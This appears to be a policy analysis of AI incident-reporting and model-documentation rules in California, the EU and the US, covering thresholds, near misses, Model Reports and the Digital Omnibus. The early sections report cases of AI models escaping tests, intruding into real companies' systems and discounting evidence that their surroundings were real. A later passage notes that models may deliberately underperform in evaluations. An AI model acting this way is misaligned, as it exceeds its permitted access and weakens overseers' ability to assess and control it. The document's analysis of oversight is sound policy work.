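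That definition also has a gap. In the Anthropic tests, people had told the models to break into systems and had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A company could say that its agents followed instructions and that the error was human. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Another company might have judged otherwise and reported nothing.

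### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that the thresholds kept early warnings from regulators. Models from at least four leading developers entered real companies' systems during tests, and no state law required the developers to report it. If a regulator had received reports of these cases as they were discovered, it might have noticed the pattern after the second or third and told every developer to check how it isolates its tests.

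However, companies can only report events they have noticed. If Anthropic didn't discover the visa applications filed in May until months later, a lower reporting threshold wouldn't have helped officials in May.

The other reading is that voluntary disclosure worked. The public learned of these incidents within months, the EU received a report it may not have been entitled to, and federal agencies published detailed guidance in October. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed first, then Meta and Google. That order slightly resembles the unravelling economists predict, in which one company's disclosure makes its rivals' silence look suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the other companies learned from the first case what to look for in their own logs, which is also a benefit of disclosure.

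But the voluntary record is uneven. The Australian government did not learn of a breach of its own health portal for about three months. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report. When a developer has disclosed nothing, a regulator can't tell whether it had no such incidents, didn't look for them, or kept quiet about them. The disclosures also came while several governments were considering stricter rules, which gave companies a strong reason to appear open. They might disclose less once that attention fades.

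On balance, the cases show that the state thresholds exclude events officials would want to know about, but not that reporting those events would have prevented any harm.

### The incidents that nobody disclosed

Both readings rely on incidents that somebody disclosed. Nobody can count the incidents that voluntary disclosure missed and no outsider found, so the known cases don't prove that voluntary disclosure catches every incident.

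The record also understates the average delay before an incident becomes public. An October incident that took as long to surface as the Philadelphia tip wouldn't become public until about January 2027, so a list compiled in December would miss it. The list for late 2026 will probably grow, even if companies have already found every incident.

Regulators could make a rough estimate of what is missing by comparing two sources, as biologists do when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. As a made-up example, suppose companies disclose 12 incidents, outsiders find 6, and 3 are on both lists. The companies disclosed half of what the outsiders found, so perhaps they disclosed half of everything:

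estimated total = 12 × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

The two lists contain 15 different incidents, so the estimate leaves about 9 that nobody has reported. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but they aren't. A breached company that complains may prompt the developer to disclose, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also wouldn't cover incidents that stayed inside a developer's own systems, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding them. These are the easiest incidents for a company to keep quiet, and they may be the best early evidence that its controls are failing.

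### The case for a wider duty, and against it

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the American states, adding near misses would matter more. SB 53 already applies to internal use, and its reporting form includes a question about it. The Hugging Face case fell outside the law because reporting requires harm. In the EU, adding incidents during training, evaluation and internal use would settle the dispute over testing.

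GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would help victims report, because a company that finds an intruding agent in its systems can't tell a regulator much if it doesn't know whose agent it was. Under GovAI's recommendations, developers would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they did.

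The usual objection to such duties is that they would produce too many reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Taken literally, that definition could include every time an agent tried to open a forbidden file and got an error message, which may happen constantly at a large developer. Regulators could end up reading thousands of nearly identical reports, as device reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did in the 1990s.

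A tighter definition would make near-miss reporting manageable. If 20 developers each reported one near miss a week, a regulator would receive 1,040 reports a year. Reading them would take about 711 hours, less than half of one analyst's year, at the average of 41 minutes that the vehicle safety agency allows for a crash report. Near misses with AI may be much harder to understand, but four or five analysts could read them all even if each report took eight hours. Developers could also report the first case of each kind individually and summarize repeats quarterly, as the FDA now allows for device malfunctions.

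Vagueness is a better objection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* noted that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The federal guidance has since supplied one, but the terms "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable", which it applies to actions and risks, are still open to dispute. A company facing fines would need clearer terms than one deciding whether to share information voluntarily. But a very precise threshold has drawbacks too, as California found. Officials could publish worked examples, starting with the cases from 2026.

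Liability may be the most serious problem. A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will therefore want the report to contain as little as possible, so a wider reporting duty could bring in more reports with less information in each.

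GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024 and also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. The deposit is nearly the opposite of the fee per report that Takáts proposed for banks, which makes sense because banks had reason to file too many reports and AI developers have reason to file too few.

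It is hard to decide how much a safe harbour should protect. If it covers the incident itself, a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting promptly. It seems better only to stop others from using the report as evidence, because victims can still sue over what they find out for themselves, and the company still has some reason to be careful. Companies may find this narrower protection less reassuring.

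In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may well be sincere, and it is also in OpenAI's interest. OpenAI has already had bad publicity from the Hugging Face incident, so it would lose relatively little from a wider duty that made its competitors disclose their own incidents.

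## Evaluation and risk reports on general-purpose models

Even under a law that covered near misses, regulators would learn only what models had already done. They can learn about risks earlier from evaluation reports. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. No incident report was due because nobody had been harmed.

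These reports can also help regulators find weak safeguards. If a model answers 60 per cent of dangerous biology questions with its safeguards off and 2 per cent with them on, a regulator knows that safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards and can ask how hard they are to get around. A clean incident record wouldn't show that dependence, because it may only mean that nobody has got around the safeguards yet.

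But testers find only what they think to look for. In the Hugging Face case, the models escaped from the test. Regulators are more likely to learn about that kind of surprise from an incident report.

### What the EU's Model Report contains

The most detailed requirements are in the EU's Code of Practice, whose final text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer must adopt a safety framework, its general plan for managing risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must then assess the model for four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for other systemic risks. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it wrote.

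The Model Report records all this in five parts:

- **The model.** How the developer built it, what it can do, how people will use it, and the principles and instructions it is meant to follow.
- **The decision.** Why the developer thinks the risks are acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, and what would make that reasoning fail.
- **The evidence.** All test results relevant to the risks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, the safeguards and their limits, and plans for the next six months of development.
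- **Outside reports.** Any available findings from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no evaluator took part.
- **Wider changes.** Anything that alters the risks more generally, such as a new training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder to follow.

The evidence must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more.

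Developers must give the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The Office doesn't approve the release, and the report could arrive on the same day as the model. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report has to cover only the decision and the wider changes. The Office may therefore have the developer's conclusion for about three weeks before it gets the test results behind it.

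A developer must update the report when something materially undermines its case for releasing the model, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new way of using the model. If the developer changes the model enough to require an updated report, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless that model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model.

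### Two reliefs

Small and mid-sized companies may include less detail in their reports to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary, but the Code doesn't specify which details they can omit. Reducing reporting requirements by company size is riskier for general-purpose models than in banking, though few small companies can afford to train a model that needs a Model Report.

The relief for similarly safe models depends on a comparison with a reference model. The reference must have gone on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. A new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

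1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No other known difference would materially raise the risk.

The developer must still file a Model Report justifying the comparison. But if the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can skip the independent evaluators, the six-monthly updates and the public summary.

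ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, objects that models with similar designs can pose different risks depending on who uses them and where. The conditions partly address this by comparing abilities and possible harms as well as design. Gradual drift may be a bigger weakness, because the conditions do not seem to stop a model that qualified this way from becoming the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scored 2 per cent higher than the one before, the last would score about 22 per cent higher than the original, although each comparison would show only a minor gain. The AI Office could guard against this by also asking for a comparison with the original reference.

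### What the drafters removed, and what they added

Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The table compares the final text with the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published four months earlier, in March 2025.

| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Within four weeks of notifying the Office about a coming model, send forecasts of its abilities, known risks and testing plans | Removed |
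| Internal use | Consider telling the Office about significant internal use of a powerful model not meant for the EU market | Removed |
| Yearly review of the safety framework | Carry out and send to the Office | Carry out |
| Quality of tests | Explain the limits of the methods; larger companies also explain why each test is valid and repeatable | Describe how each test worked; no separate explanation of validity |
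| Outside experts | Assess the risks, including by testing the model | Test the model |
| Smaller companies | Small companies may omit five listed items | Small and mid-sized companies may reduce detail throughout |
| Deadline for the Model Report | By release | Up to 15 business days after release, with an interim report |
| Publication, where needed to assess or reduce risks | Reports or summaries, including methods and reasons for release | High-level summaries; none for similarly safe models |

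The early notice is probably the most important loss. Through it, the AI Office would have learned what a developer expected a model to be able to do while the model was still in training. If serious risks could arise during development, the developer would also have had to update the notice at set milestones. The final Code keeps two partial substitutes. Developers must estimate in their safety frameworks when they will reach their next level of risk, and they must describe their plans for the following six months in each Model Report. But a developer could change those plans after filing, and the Office might not learn the details until the new model was on sale.

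The final text is stricter in other ways. The third draft had dropped any fixed schedule for updating Model Reports, but the final Code introduced the six-monthly rule. It also added the random examples from tests, which let officials check a developer's interpretation instead of relying on its description of how careful it was.

 Overall, the Office gets less warning before a release and better evidence afterwards.

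### Industry's reasons and the replies

Companies objected to duplication and detailed instructions. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that reviewing adherence and adequacy every six months would divert safety researchers to writing redundant documents. It proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risks. It also warned that prescribing particular methods would lock in current practice in a fast-changing field, and that some of the documentation could expose trade secrets.

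The drafters accepted much of this. Their notes to the third draft record a concern, especially among developers, that the reviews would create paperwork without a matching gain in safety, and they removed one of the two. The final Code also lets developers refer to information they have already sent and cover closely related models in one report. Both changes save developers work without depriving the Office of information.

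The case for updating only after major changes is weaker, because the developer decides what counts as major. A fixed date makes the developer look again even if it has noticed nothing. The six-monthly rule seems a fair compromise, because it applies only to a company's most capable models and lapses if they haven't changed.

ALLAI argues that the final Code relies heavily on existing industry practice. It complains that a limited number of open consultations were followed by closed-door workshops with developers, and that redactions and high-level summaries may leave the public with little information. The Code requires developers to prepare a Model Report before release, contrary to ALLAI's claim that it requires no model-specific reporting before deployment, but the Office may not have the full report until three weeks after release.

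### The American duty that disappeared

The United States repealed its federal duty completely. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. They had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack;
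- who held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of safety tests, including on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, and what they had done in response.

In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports. In September, the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so the requirement was in effect for about a year.

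There seems to be no public record of how many reports the department received, or of any decision they changed, so the harm from the repeal is hard to judge. The government clearly lost its right to hear about planned training runs, but it may not have been using that right much.

Voluntary testing, which began before the repeal, partly filled the gap. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published joint findings on one model from each company later that year, so the public learned more from the voluntary agreements than from the compulsory reports.

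The testing continued after the repeal, under an institute renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Officials who test a model can find problems that its developer missed and so could not have reported. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and officials who test a nearly finished model get no warning about the next training run.

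The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed on September 29, 2026, adds outside audits. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what standards to meet.

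The accord brings in Meta, which declined to sign the EU's Code. Audits could also make the companies' claims easier to check than under the old order, when developers reported their own results. Whether the audits restore the information the government lost depends on how much of the findings officials see and whether the audits cover models still in training.

### California's summaries of internal risk

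California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use can cover models that never get an EU Model Report, because that report is due only when a model goes on the market. The California statute, quoted on the reporting page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Companies can't easily avoid the duty by skipping assessments, because their published safety frameworks must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But the state receives only a summary of the assessment, and the law sets few requirements for how detailed that summary must be.

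An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers replaced publication with confidential summaries to the emergency office. The public still gets a report with each new model, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

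A developer on the standard schedule should have sent about three summaries by December 2026. The emergency office doesn't list how many it has received on its reporting page, and the annual report it must send the Legislature covers incidents, not these summaries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies are complying or how long the summaries are.

California may soon ask for more. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, he announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

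### How complete published reports are

Only three of the seven companies assessed in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. The three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and even their reports usually didn't explain how a particular test related to the risk it was meant to measure. A panel of experts graded all seven companies using evidence the institute gathered on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, though the grades covered safety practices in general and not just reporting.

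*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies, so it doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

Reporting on agents looks worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

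These studies measure only what the public can see. A regulator with an unredacted Model Report may know far more, but there seems to be no public list of the reports the AI Office has received, or any study of their quality. The gradings do suggest that without a detailed reporting duty, companies mostly don't publish fuller reports, even though they are free to.

### Whether anyone can read them

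When the Code came out, its chairs and vice-chairs praised the AI Office's staff but warned that the staff was small and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They backed a call to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people.

Reading the reports should take far fewer staff than that. The chairs expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each sent four reports or updates a year, and two specialists spent three weeks on each, the work would take about eight full-time staff. Repeating some of the tests and investigating problems would take more.

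The calculation changes if the rules cover many more models. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years. Reading three hundred reports a year at the same pace would take about 40 people. The chairs therefore urged the Commission to limit the duty to models at the frontier, for example by raising the threshold. ALLAI has the opposite concern, that a smaller model adapted for a harmful purpose could be dangerous but fall below the threshold. A threshold based partly on tested abilities would address both concerns better than one based on computing power alone, but someone would have to test the models.

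California has a similar need for expertise. *Trust but Verify* argues that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since joined the emergency office.

### What a shorter report should keep

A company asked to shorten its report could drop the conditions of each test, the results it considers unimportant, or the raw record of what the model did. Dropping the conditions does the most damage for each line saved. Suppose a company reports that a model completed 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If the model had one attempt at each task, ten attempts could raise its success rate to as much as 72 per cent, assuming that every task was equally hard and the attempts were independent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the model would fail some tasks every time. But a reader who doesn't know how many attempts the model had, or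 which tools it could use, can't tell whether 12 per cent is reassuring.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. Developers would report how they built and scored each test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same tasks and how the results affected their decisions. Most of this would take a few paragraphs per test, so leaving it out saves little work.

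An official who sees a score without its test conditions can ask for them, but can't ask about a test that the report never mentions. A developer that ran eight tests and reported only the five most favourable results would mislead officials without stating anything false. Tests in which the model seemed harmless also need reporting, because the model may have refused the task, deliberately underperformed or failed because the software broke. A one-line entry for every test, including abandoned ones, would prevent most of this loss of information.

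The raw record is the bulkiest part and the easiest to supply on request. The Code's five random examples are a modest check. If a software fault spoiled one run in ten, five examples would have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one spoiled run, while 44 would have a 99 per cent chance. Officials who doubt a result can ask for the larger sample, so developers needn't send everything at the start, but this works only if developers keep the full transcripts. The Code requires them to retain detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years but doesn't explicitly require them to keep the transcripts.

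## Model documentation and the EU simplification of 2026

Developers also have to record basic facts about each model, such as who made it, what data and computing power went into it, and how people can access it. Officials need these facts to apply the other rules, even though they don't show whether a model is dangerous.

One use is to check whether a model passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. Developers close to the line have a reason to count low, because a model below it generally needs no Model Report or incident reports. The EU's standard form, the *Model Documentation Form*, includes three figures that officials can compare, because training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

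training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The form's sample entries include 7.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> parameters, 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens and 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If all three described the same model, the formula would give about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just over a quarter of the stated total. The gap could have an innocent explanation, because the developer might have trained on the data several times or used a lot of computing power in later stages of training. A stated total far below the formula's result would be more suspicious, unless the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

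Officials could also use the records to trace a fault. If a security researcher discovers a hidden flaw in a model that other companies have adapted, officials can follow it from an adapted model back to its source, because the developer of an adapted model has to name the model it started from. Finding the other models and products that may share the flaw is harder, because the original developer's form doesn't list its customers or what others have built on its model. Officials would have to ask every developer what its model came from, or ask the original developer for a list of customers. The records may also have gaps, because the exemption for open-source models without systemic risk covers many of the models that are easiest to adapt.

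### Who gets which facts

The Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, requires a developer to have the information ready when a model goes on the market, update it when something relevant changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the release. The developer can use another format if the information is the same. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so the European Commission says it must show by other means that it meets the documentation rules.

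| | Companies building on the model | AI Office, on request | National authorities, through the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Developer, versions, release dates, models it derives from | The same, plus evidence that the model is authentic | As for the AI Office |
| Parameters | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | Total to two significant figures | A range |
| Use | Intended uses, suitable products, usage policy, hardware and software needed | Intended uses, suitable products, usage policy | As for the AI Office |
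| Training data | Types, broad sources, how the developer cleaned it | Also how the developer obtained it, how much there was, and checks for illegal material and bias | The same, with a rougher figure for the amount |
| Training method | – | Main steps and the reasons for key choices | As for the AI Office |
| Computing power for training | – | Operations to two significant figures; time in days | Order of magnitude; time as a range of months |
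| Energy for training | – | Amount and how the developer measured it | As for the AI Office |

Companies that build on a model get the information in their column without asking. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. Because they test the model in real products, they are well placed to notice faults, but they don't learn how the developer checked its data for bias unless they ask.

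The national authorities' figures are too rough for checking the computing threshold. The authorities might not be able to distinguish a model trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations from one trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This matters little, since the AI Office supervises the models.

### What an on-request duty costs here

Letting developers keep the form on file instead of submitting it saves them hardly any work, because they have to write it either way. The recommended lengths of its written answers add up to about 3,000 words. Submission wouldn't overload the AI Office either. If 20 developers each released five models a year, the Office would receive about 300,000 words, which one person could read in a week.

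Confidentiality is a better reason for the rule. The forms describe data sources and design choices that competitors would like to see, so a collection of them would be a target for theft. The Office must protect any forms it receives, but it avoids the risk of leaking them if it doesn't collect them.

The delay should be short for a single known model, because the document already exists and the Office sets the deadline for supplying it. But the Office must first state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and a national authority has to send its request through the Office.

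Knowing what to ask is a bigger problem. The Office may request only items "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. It could probably justify asking ten developers, chosen at random, for the figures needed to check the computing threshold. It would have more trouble justifying a request for ten complete forms to see whether anything looked odd, though an official reading them that way might find a problem nobody had thought of.

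The Office will probably lose the most information about models below the systemic-risk threshold. Developers of models above it send reports that may give officials a reason to ask for more, but for other models the Office has to rely mostly on tips, complaints and what developers publish, including a compulsory summary of their training data. It may not even know that a model exists. As a compromise, developers could submit only the model's name, release date, parent models and total training compute, and keep the rest on file. Officials could then check thresholds and trace adapted models without collecting the most sensitive details, although some companies would object to sharing the compute figure.

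### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU had a chance to change these rules in 2026, when it amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the law on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on July 27 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of it concerns high-risk AI systems, which are either products for sensitive uses such as hiring or safety parts of products such as medical devices.

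| Change | Kind of cut | Likely loss to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Small mid-sized companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation, as smaller ones already could | Shorter form | Depends on what the Commission leaves out of the form |
| Two items removed from the database entry for systems that their providers consider exempt | Shorter form | Small, but awkward for national authorities |
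| High-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2, 2028 for product safety parts | Later reports | 16 months of information on the first group and 12 on the second, and some systems for good |
| Machinery follows its own safety law | Duplicates removed | Little, if the Commission copies the AI duties into that law as required |
| Guidance with a voluntary template replaces a binding one for plans to monitor systems after sale | Looser format | Plans may be harder to compare |

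The simplified form has to cover the same subjects as the full one, so it could be harmless. The Commission could learn from the American bank regulators, who asked their staff which Call Report items they used before shortening the report.

The delay is the largest cut. The European Union justified it by pointing out that technical standards were late and that countries hadn't set up their authorities in time. This is a fair argument, because authorities can't use documentation before they exist. But if a system goes on sale before the new date, it and any later copies are exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. The delay therefore works partly like a higher threshold, and coverage won't fully recover when the duties begin. Even older systems must comply by August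 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

### Registration before and after the negotiations

The AI Act lets a provider decide that a system in a sensitive field isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task. The provider must then enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have dropped that requirement. Providers would still have had to write down their reasoning and show it to authorities on request, but an authority would have had to know the system existed before it could ask.

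The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in a joint opinion on January 20, 2026. They warned that it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption when they shouldn't. They were also concerned about delaying the high-risk duties.

Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement but deleted two items from the entry: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, so the first deletion mainly affects the public. The second seems to lose more than it saves. A provider can list countries in a few minutes, but without the list a Spanish official can't tell from the database which systems are on sale in Spain.

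Even so, the compromise is much better than the proposal. A short register entry takes little work and shows officials what they can ask about, which makes the duty to provide documentation on request far more useful. General-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold have no comparable register.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for more relief, calling for a two-year pause in the AI Act that would also have covered general-purpose models. That November, more than 100 civil society groups attacked the Commission's wider digital package, which also affected data protection law, as a historic rollback of digital rights. Both campaigns concerned much more than paperwork, so neither is good evidence about particular documentation requirements.

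### General-purpose models under the Omnibus

The final text cut none of the duties for general-purpose models and left the articles on documentation, evaluations and incident reports unchanged. Its only amendment to the chapter on these models concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force through a separate act, and it must publish its assessment of whether each code is adequate.

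Some products built on these models did get a short extension. Companies whose systems generated text, images, audio or video before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to start marking the output as artificial. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the deferral doesn't extend to other transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes. The deferral doesn't affect what regulators receive about the models.

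The Omnibus may even give the AI Office more information. The Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the Office can:

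- enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff;
- order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data;
- fine a company for every day that it refuses to cooperate, up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

These powers apply to systems, so they cover a developer's chatbot but not directly the model inside it. An inspector who examines the chatbot will probably learn about the model too. The law limits the use of what inspectors collect to the AI Act's purposes, which include supervising models. The power to enter premises will be less useful against developers whose engineers and records are mostly in the United States. Inspections also need skilled staff, and the law promises the Office adequate resources but doesn't set a number.

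The Omnibus also strengthens the flow of information between companies. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and the Omnibus added fines for failing to do so. This duty starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

### What companies publish without much compulsion

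The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of what developers disclose when the law requires little of them. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their leading models. Thirty-four indicators covered what went into the model, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

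| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies' own reports; researchers' searches for 6 | 41 | 95 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches | 37 | 54 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies clearly have a lot of freedom to choose.

The averages are a poor guide to the trend because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. The researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies made new information public on about 17 indicators each. Reporting was voluntary, and only 7 of the 23 companies that the researchers approached in 2025 submitted a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024.

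Individual cases are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were especially reluctant to publish several facts that the EU's form covers. They scored an average of 15 per cent on the five indicators about the size, content and accessibility of training data. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training run used. The developers of the models that probably used the most computation were among those that revealed the least about it, so outsiders can't do the threshold check on the models for which it matters most.

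### Why the public record is an imperfect guide

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI didn't publish the computing total for the models that Wan and colleagues assessed. All five have signed the full Code, so they have agreed to record that figure and give it to the AI Office on request. For models they released before August 2025, this doesn't apply until August 2027.

But the Office gets no information from a form it never requests. It could know less about a model below the systemic-risk threshold than someone who has read IBM's website carefully.

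Companies also have different reasons for publishing information and for giving it to a regulator. The three highest scorers sell mainly to other businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they buy. A company that sells mostly to consumers gains less from publishing such details, but may still keep good records because the EU can fine it.

The scores also don't measure what a regulator would have on file. The Index gives credit for publishing a staff organisation chart, which the EU's form doesn't include. It can also give credit to a company that says it lacks a figure, such as its energy use, and names the supplier that has it. That is useful to know, but a regulator would still have to get the figure.

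Companies that had signed at least part of the Code scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't, but this doesn't show that the Code made them more open. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the Code, think it came too late to affect the 2025 scores, and companies that were already fairly open may have been more willing to sign.

A later edition could test whether the Code has increased public disclosure, but it couldn't show what regulators receive. The AI Office could help fill that gap without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many forms it has requested, which fields it asked for and how long developers took to reply.

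## One report for several regulators

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change reporting on general-purpose models, but the EU is still negotiating a companion law that would let companies report a cyberattack once instead of several times. Such reforms are popular because they seem to save work without depriving anyone of information. They do if every authority still receives the full report, but governments that merge reports often also change what companies must report, or leave one authority without a copy.

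### Three designs

Suppose that in one year companies must tell a privacy regulator about 40 cyberattacks that exposed personal data, and an energy regulator about 30 that cut off electricity. Ten attacks did both, so companies file 70 reports about 60 attacks. Letting companies send one report to both regulators can remove 10 filings without losing any information. If companies then report fewer than 60 attacks, at least one regulator no longer hears about every attack it used to.

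With a single portal, a company files once and the portal sends the report to every authority entitled to it. Each authority can keep its own reporting threshold. But if the form includes only the questions that all the authorities share, the energy regulator may no longer learn which substations failed. Adding questions for each authority would fix this, but companies would save less work.

Under recognition, one authority accepts a report that the company made to another. The accepting authority gives up control of the form and the deadline. If nobody has to send it a copy, it may not hear about the attack.

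A national standard replaces the local duties. In the example, regulators would still get reports of all 60 attacks if the standard covered attacks of either kind, but they would get reports of just 10 if it covered only attacks that were both kinds at once.

| Design | What survives | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single portal | Each authority's right to a report, and its threshold | Local detail, if the form asks only common questions |
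| Recognition | The facts that the other regime collects, if it shares them | Local detail, control over deadlines, and sometimes the report itself |
| National standard | Whatever the standard requires | Any stricter local threshold, and the local authority's right to a report |

### What a second report can reveal

All three designs can also remove a second check on the same facts. American power companies report cyber incidents to the Department of Energy and, under a separate rule, through NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a gap between what companies told the department and what reached NERC. That gap was part of the evidence behind the federal energy regulator's 2018 order that NERC extend its rule to attempted attacks. NERC still counted only 16 reports in the new rule's first four years,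 and none met its definition of a fully reportable incident.

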